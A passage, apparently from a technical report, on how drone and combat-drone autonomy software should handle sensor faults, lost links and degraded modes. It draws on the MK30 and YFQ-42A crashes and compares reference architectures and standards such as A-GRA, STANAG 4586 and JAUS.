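| Take the lower | 95 m | Climbs 15 m | 135 m | 110 m |
| Average | 107.5 m | Climbs 2.5 m | 122.5 m | 97.5 m |
| Use the forecast | 119 m | Descends 9 m | 111 m | 86 m |

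Given the same two altimeter readings, one product climbs 15 metres and another descends 9. Averaging the readings gives an estimate that is 12.5 metres out whichever altimeter is right. Comparing them with the forecast works best if the fault appeared suddenly. If the higher altimeter had slowly drifted upward, the forecast would have drifted with it, as it does with a slowly growing GPS error, and the filter would reject the only good reading.

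When sensors disagree, taking the lower height reading helps keep the aircraft from hitting the ground but could send it up into a teammate's airspace. It is also dangerous when the software is deciding whether the aircraft has landed, because a falsely low reading can stop the motors in the air. A specification therefore needs a rule for each use of the height rather than a single rule for each sensor.

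A third altimeter that reads 118 metres largely settles the conflict, because its reading is half a standard error from the 120-metre reading and 5.4 standard errors from the 95-metre one. Software that takes the middle value uses 118 metres, and software that averages the two readings in agreement uses 119 metres. Averaging all three gives 111 metres, because the faulty reading still has a third of the weight.

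The extra sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if its standard error were 8 metres, a reading of 118 would be about 36 times as likely if the 120 reading were correct as it would be if the 95 were. A cheap sensor that works in a different way can therefore be more useful than another copy of an expensive one.

### Shared causes

Voting among redundant sensors works when they fail independently. If each of three altimeters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on about 3 flights in a million. But if 5 per cent of each altimeter's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a bug in shared software, that cause alone will produce a wrong majority on 50 flights in a million. Adding two more identical altimeters would make it negligibly rare for a majority to fail independently, but it would not reduce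 the number of flights affected by the shared cause.

One fault can also corrupt two estimates that look unrelated. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reported on a drone that climbed out of a display of 540. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to wrong estimates of both satellite position and altitude. The software calculated that the drone was descending and added thrust. The drone climbed to 196 metres and crossed its programmed boundary, where its motors cut out automatically. It landed 50 metres outside the area that the operator had kept clear of people. The satellite height and the altitude estimate might well have agreed, so comparing them might not have revealed the fault.

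### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that one cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) while preparing to land. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). A fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds, so an operator would have had almost no time to intervene.

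The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the loss of power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The board told the New York Post that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to DroneDJ (2025).

The rest of the usual account is less certain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, blamed faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and said the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. The board's statement of probable cause mentions neither lidar nor rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Three unnamed people, not the NTSB, told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor its predecessor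 had carried.

By their account, the earlier MK27 had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. Its software registered a landing when two of the three sensors indicated one, so a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors. If the account is right, this is a good argument for a check based on physical contact. But the two switches made up a majority, so mud that jammed both could have overridden a correct lidar reading.

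Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. Bloomberg also paraphrased an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, which suggests that Amazon doesn't dispute removing them. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* adds that the company now relies on "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent false readings from causing crashes. Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how these inputs work, so outsiders can't judge whether a single cause could corrupt them all.

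A designer can also check for a landing without adding another sensor. If the software cut thrust by 10 per cent before stopping the motors, a hovering drone would start to accelerate downwards at about 1 metre per second squared, which even a cheap accelerometer can detect, while a drone on the ground would stay where it was. This check doesn't use the altitude reading, so a fault in the altitude software wouldn't affect it unless the same update had also broken the accelerometer data.

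In January 2025 an Amazon spokesperson told DroneDJ that the MK30 was designed "to safely respond to unknown events in a known way". In the December crashes, two aircraft with the same software received the same kind of wrong reading and responded in the same way, so they would have passed a test that checked only whether their behavior matched. Amazon paused its commercial flights in January to change the software. It said dust around its Phoenix operation could also, in extremely rare cases, make altitude data inaccurate. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes in March.

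Identical aircraft can also share a gap in their information. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, Amazon's ground crews had scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 that morning, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet. The record gives no probable cause, but both drones were following the same plan through an area that crews had last checked before the crane was there.

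### Moving the software to another aircraft

Mission software that handles a failed sensor well on one aircraft may handle it badly on another, because its rules contain assumptions about the aircraft, some of which are easy to miss.

A holding pattern that one aircraft can fly may stall a heavier one. An aircraft's stalling speed rises with the square root of its weight and, in a level turn at bank angle φ, with the square root of 1/cos φ. If an aircraft stalls at 60 metres per second in straight and level flight, it stalls at about 64 in a turn banked at 30 degrees, so it can fly a hold that the mission software sets at 70 with that bank. An otherwise identical aircraft that is 20 per cent heavier stalls at about 71 in the same turn, so it cannot. Its flight autonomy should refuse the request and either speed up, which burns more fuel, or bank less, which widens the turn, though a crew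 used to the lighter aircraft will expect neither.

Manoeuvre limits and delays affect how early the software has to react, so the same mission software can pass a test on one aircraft and fail it on another. Suppose an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second starts to avoid an obstacle 700 metres ahead and has to miss it by 150 metres. It has 3.5 seconds. An aircraft that can accelerate sideways at 3 g moves about 180 metres in that time, which is enough. One limited to 1 g moves only about 60 metres. If a 3 g aircraft takes half a second longer to respond to a request, it moves only about 132 metres and the manoeuvre fails.

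A rule that depends on the number of sensors may not work on every aircraft. "Return if fewer than three altimeters agree" is sensible on an aircraft with four, but an aircraft with two could never have three agree, so the rule would keep it on the ground. Sensor placement also matters. When an aircraft rolls at 90 degrees per second, a GPS antenna 3 metres out along the wing moves at 4.7 metres per second relative to the fuselage. Navigation software subtracts that motion using the antenna's recorded location. If the software came from an aircraft with its antenna on the centreline and the recorded location was not updated, every fast roll adds a false velocity. The navigation filter may then reject good GPS readings, but only in hard manoeuvres, so a test in gentle flight would miss the fault.

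A slower computer can change a decision even when the inputs are correct. Suppose a planner picks the best route it can find in a tenth of a second. If it compares 10,000 routes on one computer and 4,000 on another, it may choose a different route. Other programs running on the same computer can have a similar effect, so moving the software to another computer could make its behaviour vary more from run to run, as well as differ from its behaviour on the original.

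Most of these assumptions end up in configuration data, the files that tell general-purpose software which aircraft it is flying, where the antennas are and what lies on the route. An error in such a file gives the software plausible but false information from take-off. NTSB Reports (2026) describes the crash of a Pelican Cargo, a drone made by Pyka, which hit a tree as it descended to land. The tree was about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the planners had missed it. The NTSB blamed the inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor to check that figure against, and according to the board's account, such equipment could have detected the tree and aborted the landing.

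### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Defense One (2026) reports that the company and the Air Force investigated the crash jointly. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May after about six weeks.

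*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) gives more detail from the company's president, David Alexander. General Atomics' standard autopilot, for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard, has flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make tight turns without overstressing the airframe. The older autopilot's record could not replace experience with the new one, which had flown about 43 times.

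Trimble describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. This kind of software works backwards through a mathematical model of the aircraft, from the desired motion to the control movements that should produce it. The model includes weight and centre of gravity. In an invented example, the model places the centre of gravity 20 centimetres ahead of the point at which the aircraft would become neutrally stable, but it is really only 10 centimetres ahead. The aircraft's tendency to return to its original angle is then half what the model predicts, and a given tail movement changes the angle of the wings to the airflow about twice as much. The commands also have limits that vary with speed, which Alexander called a really complicated part of the design. General Atomics didn't say in its statement how large the real error was, or whether it came from a wrong number or a wrong formula.

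The fault was in the flight autonomy software, or autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that this is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI are developing for the programme, so the crash is not evidence that swapping mission software is dangerous. General Atomics had praised how accurately the aircraft carried out commands during February's Sidekick flight, but that flight did not show that the autopilot would handle every weight and balance correctly.

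The crash is relevant to moving software between airframes because mission software also needs the aircraft's weight to calculate fuel use and turning limits. Using one figure for both layers prevents the disagreements that may arise if each keeps its own, but any mistake in it affects both. It is probably better to share the figure and check it against a measurement. Suppose the engine produces 20,000 newtons of thrust and the file gives a mass of 4,000 kilograms. Ignoring drag and friction, the aircraft should accelerate along the runway at 5 metres per second squared. If it accelerates at only 4.5, either it is about 11 per cent heavier than the figure in the file or the engine is weak, and either is a good reason to stop. This check wouldn't detect a wrong centre of gravity, but load sensors in the landing gear could measure both weight and centre of gravity before the aircraft moved.

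### UniPilot on different robots

Researchers have moved autonomy software between machines that differ much more than two combat drones do. *UniPilot* (Kulkarni, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2025) describes an 829-gram module that navigates without GPS and contains its own computer, lidar, radar, cameras and inertial sensor. The researchers mounted it on a small collision-tolerant quadrotor, a four-legged robot and an aircraft that can take off vertically and fly on a wing.

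The quadrotor explored part of a Norwegian mine and returned to its starting point. It also explored and inspected an oil tanker's dark cargo tank and an industrial process tank, where the team capped its height at 3 metres for safety. The legged robot explored an underground site at the team's university in Trondheim and came back. The evidence is weakest for the vertical take-off aircraft, which the team used only for mapping and kept in hovering mode. In the fastest test, a person flew the quadrotor at up to about 14 metres per second while the module built a map.

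These are good results for portability, but they don't test much of what makes portability hard on a CCA. UniPilot carries its own sensors and computer, so their number, relative positions and processing speed stay the same from one robot to the next. Mission software on a CCA has to use whatever the aircraft maker has installed. UniPilot still needed some changes for the legged robot. The team raised the module on a platform so that the lidar could scan the ground, and added a map of ground height so that the planner could discard routes the robot couldn't walk.

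Kulkarni and colleagues didn't deliberately disable or corrupt any sensor. They compared navigation using lidar and an inertial sensor with navigation using the same sensors plus radar, and the two estimated paths differed by about 6 centimetres on average. That shows adding radar did little harm when the lidar was working. They rely on earlier work to show its value in smoke or repetitive surroundings. Most of the experiments used only the lidar and inertial sensor to estimate position, so the module's variety of sensors provided less protection than its parts list suggests.

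UniPilot has a separate collision-avoidance program that deals directly with a shared cause of failure. As the robot travels, its position estimate drifts and its map becomes inconsistent, so the planner may send it through an obstacle. The separate program is a neural network that steers using raw images from a depth camera and doesn't consult the map. The camera's range is only 4 metres, which the robot would cover in about 0.3 seconds at 14 metres per second, so the method suits slow flight in confined spaces much better than fast flight.

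The team also measured timing, a test that would be easy to repeat when moving software to a new airframe. In a 520-second bench test, the intervals between camera images varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.3 milliseconds. In that time, a robot moving at 14 metres per second travels about 2 centimetres, and a combat drone moving at 200 metres per second travels about 26 centimetres.

### Rapid switching between modes

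Each check on a sensor needs a threshold, and a fault close to the threshold can make the software enter and leave a degraded mode repeatedly. In the two-altimeter example, the software might compare the readings once a second and enter a "height uncertain" mode whenever they differ by more than three standard errors, or 12.7 metres. If one altimeter develops a bias of exactly 12.7 metres, random error will put about half the comparisons above the threshold. Software that leaves the mode as soon as the difference falls below the threshold will then change mode about 30 times a minute.

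The remedies for a fluctuating GPS signal also work here: a stricter threshold for leaving than for entering, which engineers call hysteresis, and a minimum run of good readings. With random errors that follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another, they have this effect:

| Rule for leaving the mode | Mode changes per minute with a 12.7 m bias | Average time to leave after the bias disappears |
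|---|---|---|
| One gap below 12.7 m | 30 | About 1 second |
| One gap below 8.5 m | About 14 | About 1 second |
| Ten gaps in a row below 8.5 m | Almost none | About 13 seconds |

A separate threshold alone halves the switching. Adding the ten-second requirement nearly eliminates it, but keeps the aircraft in a degraded mode about 12 seconds longer, including after false alarms. Two healthy altimeters will differ by more than 12.7 metres about ten times an hour, so an aircraft with this rule would spend about two minutes of every hour in a degraded mode unnecessarily.

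Requiring three large gaps in a row before entering the mode would remove almost all of those false alarms. It would also delay the response to a large fault by about two seconds, in which an aircraft descending at 10 metres per second loses 20 metres. A buyer can avoid much of this trade-off by having the software respond in two stages. It can stop a descent after one bad comparison, and wait for several before it abandons the task and turns for home. During a false alarm, the pilot would then see a brief pause in the descent but keep the use of the aircraft.

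Some modes, such as the "safe contingent landing" of Amazon's MK30 drone, can't be reversed once they start. According to FLYING, the drone uses this mode after meeting unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, and in rare cases when several systems fail. It changes from forward to vertical flight, looks for a clear spot and lands, and Amazon sends a team to collect it. An MK30 did this in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable in Waco, Texas. A one-way mode stops the aircraft from switching back and forth between modes, but every false alarm ends the flight. Over water or hostile territory, a false alarm would probably also lose the aircraft, so the threshold for entering such a mode has to depend on where the aircraft is.

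Failures can also overlap. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of the MK30's contingent landing on 21 February 2025. Amazon had placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the aircraft. A combat drone might lose its data link while its altimeters disagree. The lost link calls for a return to base, but the disagreement calls for a climb, which might take the drone out of its permitted airspace.

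The specification has to rank these responses and define whether the order of the failures matters. Suppose two products both return home when the link fails and hold when GPS fails, but one keeps the first mode it enters and the other always switches to the mode for the latest failure. They will behave identically in every single-failure test. But if the link drops and GPS fails ten seconds later, the first will continue home while the second stops returning and circles.

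## What a reference architecture must specify

The two products in the last example, one flying home and the other circling, could both comply with the same message standard. The standard ensures that each can read a report of a failed link, but separate rules have to specify what the aircraft does next.

### One valid message, two readings

A message can have every field in the right format and still be misread if the sender and receiver use different units. NATO's standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, expresses all angles in radians. Another drone protocol, described in Skybrush's *Data types used in messages*, always uses degrees. An aircraft whose software reads a heading of 1.5 as radians flies almost due east, while one whose software reads it as degrees flies almost due north. If both start from the same point at 200 metres per second, they are 16 kilometres apart after a minute.

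A reference architecture must specify what a reported uncertainty means, because a misreading can go unnoticed for years. Suppose flight autonomy reports a horizontal position error of 220 metres, and an aircraft must leave the area when its 95 per cent error radius, the distance that 95 per cent of errors fall within, exceeds 500 metres. One vendor reads 220 as a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in both horizontal directions, the 95 per cent radius is 2.45 times that, or 539 metres, so this vendor's aircraft leaves. Another vendor reads 220 as the 95 per cent radius, so its aircraft stays. With good GPS, the reported error is only a few metres and both aircraft stay, so ordinary flights would not reveal the difference.

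This problem applies directly to the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, describe as a "messaging standard". The U.S. Air Force has been frank about the limits of such standards in its *OAM Brochure*, which covers Open Mission Systems, an older standard for connecting mission equipment, and the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), the standard for mission-level orders. The brochure promises "Plug and Talk" rather than plug and play, and mentions that many UCI fields are optional.

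Optional fields are a common source of disagreement between products. If a sender omits the uncertainty of a position, some software fills in zero, and a navigation filter that reads zero uncertainty will move its estimate straight to the reported position. Another product may treat the missing value as unknown and discard the report.

Translation between versions adds more gaps. According to Liu and Noble, UCI lacks a common implementation, and programmes write their own extensions, which need translators. If one programme adds a field for the source of a position and another lacks that field, the translator has to drop the information. The planned UCI 3.0 would give every programme the same core messages and put the rest into separate profiles. That should reduce the number of translators, but vendors could still interpret a core message differently.

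### What each input must carry

Six items largely determine how a receiver should use a reading. For a position report, a specification could define them like this:

| Item | What to specify | What the receiver does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Metres, seconds and radians in every message | Needs no field, because the specification fixes the units |
| Reference frame | The Earth model, and whether height is above sea level, the ground or that model | Discards the report |
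| Time of measurement | When the sensor took the reading | Displays the position but does not steer by it |
| Uncertainty | One standard deviation in each direction | Assumes the error exceeds every limit |
| Validity | Whether the sender's own checks passed | Assumes they failed |
| Source | Every sensor that contributed | Does not count the report as independent confirmation |

STANAG 4586 is fairly strict about the first three. Its Edition 3 text, which has no promulgation date, requires metric units wherever possible, positions on the WGS-84 Earth model that GPS uses, and bearings clockwise from true north. Times are in milliseconds since the start of 2000, in a five-byte counter that runs out in 2034, when aircraft bought this decade could well still be flying. The counter then restarts at zero, and unless the software allows for this, a team that settles conflicting claims by keeping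 the newest would keep the oldest instead.

A message's time of arrival is a poor substitute for the time its data was measured. A teammate flying at 250 metres per second will be 750 metres beyond the position it measured three seconds ago. STANAG 4586 is inconsistent about delay. One passage refers to maximum latencies set out in the same appendix, but a later one disclaims any fixed or maximum latency between the control station and the module that translates messages for the aircraft. A receiver should therefore calculate each message's age from its time stamp.

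Uncertainty and validity also need separate fields, because uncertainty describes the normal size of the error, while validity covers the chance that something has gone wrong. A position computed from a false GPS signal can have a stated uncertainty of 3 metres and be wrong by 5 kilometres. MAVLink's *Dialect* documents a transponder status message that makes a similar distinction, with one four-bit value for accuracy and another for integrity.

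The source field prevents an aircraft from mistaking a teammate's GPS-based data for an independent check on its own GPS. If the teammate calculates its position from GPS and then measures the distance to this aircraft by radio, one false GPS signal covering both aircraft could corrupt both positions.

The specification must define how to handle a missing field for each use of the data. For example, a track without an uncertainty estimate is useless for correcting navigation, but it may be the only sign of an aircraft ahead, so collision avoidance software should keep it and assume a large error. Testers can check these rules by deleting one field at a time.

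### Contracts for behaviour

Once vendors interpret the inputs the same way, the specification can define how the software must behave for given inputs. It can do this with behavioural contracts of the form "if these inputs hold, this behaviour is guaranteed; otherwise enter this degraded mode". For example, the aircraft stays in its patrol area while the estimated 95 per cent position error is below 500 metres; otherwise it enters "position degraded" within one second. Liu and Noble report that A-GRA's maintainers have been adding "testable pre-conditions" to part of the architecture, which sounds like the first half of such a contract, the conditions on its inputs.

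The condition must be something the aircraft can measure. One example is "if the estimated error is below 500 metres", as long as the buyer has also checked that the estimate is reliable. "If GPS is correct" is unsuitable because a false signal can look correct on board.

The contract below covers GPS loss combined with a lost link. Its numbers are invented, and a real buyer would choose its own for each aircraft and mission.

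| Clause | Requirement for the mode "isolated" |
|---|---|
| Entry condition | Fewer than 6 of the last 60 once-a-second link messages got through in at least one direction, and fewer than 3 of the last 10 once-a-second GPS positions passed their checks. The order of the failures does not matter. |
| Time limits | Enter the mode within 1 second of meeting both conditions. Turn for home within 60 seconds of entry, or immediately if the estimated 95 per cent position error exceeds 500 metres. |
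| Permitted behaviours | Hold until the time limit, then fly the return route loaded before take-off, at its reserved height. Leave the route only to avoid the ground or another aircraft. Circle in the recovery area, and land once an independent source confirms the position to within 20 metres. If fuel reaches the reserve first, end the flight in the unpopulated area chosen before take-off. |
| Forbidden behaviours | Starting a task, releasing a weapon or choosing a different contingency behaviour. |
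| Exit condition | If at least 54 of the last 60 messages got through in both directions, change to "GPS lost". If GPS has passed its checks for 60 seconds and agrees with a source it has not corrected, change to "lost link". If both recover, leave the degraded modes. In every case, continue home until the operator orders otherwise. |
| Required report | Record the entry time, the cause, the last trusted position, the estimated error, the fuel and the intended route. Transmit these every 10 seconds, even with no reply, and within 5 seconds of the link returning. |

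Counting messages in both directions avoids the problems of a simple timer, but it adds delay. After a sudden and total link failure, the count takes 55 seconds to drop below 6.

The hold is short because the aircraft's position estimate gets worse while it waits. Suppose the aircraft is 200 kilometres from home, flies at 200 metres per second and has no fallback navigation, and its accelerometer has a bias of one thousandth of g that keeps pointing the same way. If the aircraft leaves as soon as GPS fails, it arrives with a position error of about 4.3 kilometres. If it holds for five minutes first, the error is about 6.6 kilometres. If only the data link had failed, a five-minute hold would use extra fuel but would not increase the position error.

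Even 4.3 kilometres is far too much for a landing, and it determines how large the recovery area must be. An aircraft circling with a 5-kilometre radius could be more than 9 kilometres from the intended centre, and further if it circles for long. Planners therefore need to reserve a large area or fit a landing aid that works without GPS.

The last resort an aircraft is permitted depends heavily on where it flies. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) describes a planned offshore delivery flight in which the drone can return home or, as a last resort, deliberately crash into the sea. The paper rules out a deliberate crash for humanitarian flights, because there may be no known safe place for it and relief workers may need the drone again. A reference architecture can require every mission to define a last resort, but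 it can't sensibly choose one for all of them.

The exit condition is harder to specify. Requiring an independent source protects against a false GPS signal, but an aircraft without a camera or other fallback may never meet that requirement. A buyer could drop it for those aircraft and accept the risk of a false signal, or leave them in "isolated" until the link returns.

Writing a contract like this for every combination of failures is impractical, because eight inputs that can each work or fail produce 256 combinations. A specification can include full contracts for the combinations that matter most and cover the rest with a ranked list of priorities: avoid the ground and other aircraft, stay out of closed airspace, keep enough fuel to land, and then do the task. If the link fails while two altimeters disagree, the aircraft would first climb to a height that is safe on either reading, entering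 closed airspace only if it had no other way to avoid the ground, and then return home.

### Who has the final word

The operator, mission autonomy, flight autonomy and the run-time monitor can issue conflicting commands. A workable order of precedence is the monitor, flight autonomy, the operator, then mission autonomy. The monitor and flight autonomy should have authority over very little.

The monitor may override any command that is about to break one of a few hard limits, such as height above the ground, but it must hand control back afterwards. Flight autonomy may refuse or reduce a request that would stall or overstress the aircraft. The operator decides everything else, and mission autonomy fills in whatever the operator has not specified.

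The monitor's commands should still pass through flight autonomy's limits. A monitor that commands a 5 g pull-up to avoid the ground could break an aircraft built for 3 g, so it has to start a gentler recovery sooner.

The human operator ranks below two programs in authority because the operator's picture of a fast drone is often out of date. With a two-second delay, the aircraft is 400 metres from where the display shows it. The strongest reason to give the operator more authority is that a monitor can be faulty. If a failed altimeter makes the monitor force the aircraft to climb again and again, someone has to be able to stop it. The operator should be able to switch off a named monitor with a confirmed order, though only while the data link works, and the aircraft should record that order.

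The specification must also state which decisions pass from the operator to mission autonomy when the link is lost. Nagarajan and colleagues discuss an existing drone framework that leaves flight-plan changes to the pilot, and they note that a pilot on the ground may not be able to respond in time over an unreliable link. In the contract above, very few decisions pass to mission autonomy, because the crew chose the route and the last resort before take-off. Each order also needs a sequence number and an expiry time, so that a delayed message can't revive an order the operator has replaced.

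Every refusal should produce a report. Under STANAG 4586, the control station sends the aircraft a set of activities and the conditions for each, such as "before waypoint 9". The aircraft replies whether it can meet each condition. Each condition has its own number, so the operator can see which one is preventing an activity. If circumstances change in flight, the aircraft sends a new reply. An architecture could use the same pattern to report when flight autonomy reduces a turn or a monitor takes over.

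### How a monitor and backup work

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM International, describes how to keep complex aircraft software within safe bounds at run time. The design works in a loop:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data and passes it on.
2. The complex function, here mission autonomy, proposes a command.
3. A safety monitor works out whether the aircraft could still recover if it followed that command for a moment longer.
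4. If it could, a switch passes the command to flight autonomy. If not, the switch selects a recovery function, which flies a simple manoeuvre such as a climb or a turn away.
5. Once the aircraft is safely inside its limits, the switch gives control back.

With this design, engineers have to check only the simple parts to the highest standard. They can then change mission autonomy often, at least as far as the monitored limits are concerned. The monitor doesn't ensure that mission autonomy makes sensible choices, and it doesn't enforce limits that nobody included.

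The monitor has to act before the last point at which recovery is possible, and that point depends on the aircraft. In the racetrack example, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second had a turn radius of 5 kilometres. If it flies straight at a boundary, it needs 5 kilometres to turn parallel to the boundary, plus 200 metres if the switch takes a second. An aircraft at the same speed but limited to 30 degrees of bank needs about 7 kilometres to turn, so with the first aircraft's setting it would cross the boundary by about 2 kilometres. Monitors running the same code therefore need different settings for different airframes.

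The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path a recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a one-second roll loses 100 metres of height and the pull-up loses about another 135. The system waits until nearly the last moment to avoid interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it.

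In both designs, a monitor that uses a failed sensor can fail together with the software it checks. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a 20-degree slope and its position estimate is wrong by 500 metres. The map can then show the ground 180 metres lower than it really is, which is more than an extra safety margin of 50 metres would cover. Mission autonomy plans a path into the hill, and the monitor does not flag it because both use the same wrong position.

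If the aircraft detects that GPS has failed, the monitor can allow for the position error by using the highest ground within the estimated error radius, and enlarging that radius as the position estimate drifts. An aircraft returning home with a 4-kilometre error would then have to fly above every hill within 4 kilometres of its estimated position. It would be safe but unable to fly low, and crews should expect it to climb.

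A false GPS position is more dangerous than a lost signal because the estimated position error stays small. The best protection is a sensor that doesn't depend on position, such as a radar altimeter pointing at the ground. UniPilot applied the same principle by steering around obstacles with raw camera images instead of its map. But a downward-looking altimeter gives little warning of a cliff ahead, so an independent sensor must also detect the danger in time.

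The monitor also needs its own contract. For example, if it has no valid height for two seconds, it could report that it is unavailable, and mission autonomy would then have to climb to a preset height. Without such a rule, one vendor's monitor might switch off without reporting it, while another's commands a recovery that the aircraft doesn't need.

### What existing standards cover

The architectures closest to combat drones have the least public material on degraded behaviour. Open Arsenal's overview of A-GRA describes portability and competition but doesn't mention degraded modes. In June 2026, a month before the public release, Liu and Noble listed "error-handling" among A-GRA's high-priority flight-test objectives. The maintainers evidently regard it as important and still needed to demonstrate it in flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture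 (AMS GRA)* describes the companion architecture for sensors and other mission equipment, which has absorbed Open Mission Systems. It concentrates on interfaces and central message formats. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) introduces version 2.5, which defines messages and interaction patterns but leaves the encoding and transport to each programme.

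The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, or JAUS, comes closer to standardising a contingency behaviour. SAE International's *JAUS Autonomous Capabilities Service Set* (2019) defines one service that detects and recovers from the loss of communications with a control station, and another that takes the vehicle back along the path it has travelled. Retracing a path suits a ground robot better than a jet. An aircraft with a 5-kilometre turn radius finishes a U-turn 10 kilometres to one side of its old path, and once back on that path it may meet teammates coming the other way. Without GPS, its position estimate would also drift as it retraced the path.

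Two open navigation standards that grew out of US military research could together supply much of what the input table requires. All Source Positioning and Navigation (ASPN) defines messages for measurements from many kinds of navigation sensor, including when each measurement was valid and how uncertain it was. pntOS is a framework of plug-in modules for the software that combines those measurements. Neither standard covers anything beyond the navigation estimate, so another part of the architecture must handle the decision to leave an area when that estimate becomes poor.

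| Text | What it standardises | Public material on degraded behaviour | Access to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GRA | Messages linking mission autonomy, flight autonomy and operators | Error-handling is a flight-test objective; the overview mentions no modes | Through Open Arsenal |
| AMS GRA | Interfaces between mission hardware and software | None in the overview | Through Open Arsenal |
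| UCI 2.5 | Mission-level messages and interaction patterns | None in the introduction | Free on GitHub |
| STANAG 4586, Edition 3 | Messages between control station and aircraft | Heartbeat and data-link fallback messages; conditions on activities | Undated text free online |
| JAUS AS8024 | Services for autonomous vehicles | Services for lost communications and for retracing a path | Sold by SAE; only a summary is free |
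| ASPN | Navigation measurements | Time and uncertainty of each measurement | Open |
| pntOS | Modules for navigation software | Combining whichever sensors are available | Open |

An overview that mentions no degraded modes is weak evidence that the full specification has none. A buyer should check the A-GRA documents and the UCI message schema for required fields, time limits and named modes, and check STANAG 4586's route and waypoint tables for a way to load a lost-link route. The buyer has to write anything missing into the contract.

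Some of the standards list what they leave out. NATO's text states that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because the standard does not cover operators' proficiency or the plan for using the aircraft. The *PYRAMID Technical Standard Guidance* (2025), written for the UK's reference architecture for air systems, has separate sections on control architecture, constraints, dependencies, autonomy and health management, which would be sensible headings for anyone writing the missing parts.

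Compliance can also be partial. Liu and Noble report that five companies building the same communications function had passed 9, 10, 13, 13 and 14 of 14 conformance tests. The perfect score had yet to be independently verified, and work was continuing, so the lower scores may have risen since. A buyer told that a product "complies" should ask which tests it passed and whether any of them removed an input.

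### Prescribing behaviour or only limits

A vendor can reasonably object that contracts like the one above freeze today's design. The architecture could instead specify only limits and reports, requiring the aircraft to stay out of closed airspace, land with its fuel reserve intact and tell the crew what it is about to do. Vendors could then compete on everything else.

Prescribing behaviour has drawbacks. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that simple, rigid rules may guarantee only that the aircraft survives, while software that accounts for its remaining goals, fuel and landing sites could also complete more missions. They derive requirements for such software but don't test it against rigid rules, so the size of the gain is unknown. RAND's *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study* examined a similar trade-off between performance and standard interfaces, with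 examples from electronic warfare and missile defence. Rules also take effort to maintain. Liu and Noble mention reworking A-GRA's test tools to keep pace with revisions, and every prescribed behaviour adds something that those tools must check.

Civil aviation has left manufacturers and operators to choose their own lost-link procedures. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a George Mason University student project for the research organisation MITRE, found that these procedures differed, which made drones less predictable for air traffic controllers. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, has since written common procedures in DO-400. Unmanned Airspace compares them to the procedures for aircraft whose radios fail, and notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration would have to formally consider them before they became official guidance.

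A written procedure can also be tested against alternatives before it becomes compulsory. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues) simulated large drones on nine routes. Four were normal routes, four followed current lost-link procedures, and one took a more cautious path through quieter airspace. Nobody could run that comparison if each vendor's software chose its own route by a secret method.

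The choice between prescribing behaviour and setting limits should depend mainly on whether the aircraft can still report its intentions to the crew. If GPS fails but the data link works, limits and reports are probably enough. Aircraft may leave at different times after losing GPS, but this needn't surprise the crew if each aircraft reports its remaining time. If the link fails, the aircraft can't report its intentions, so the crew needs to know its behaviour beforehand, and prescribing that behaviour is worth the drawbacks.

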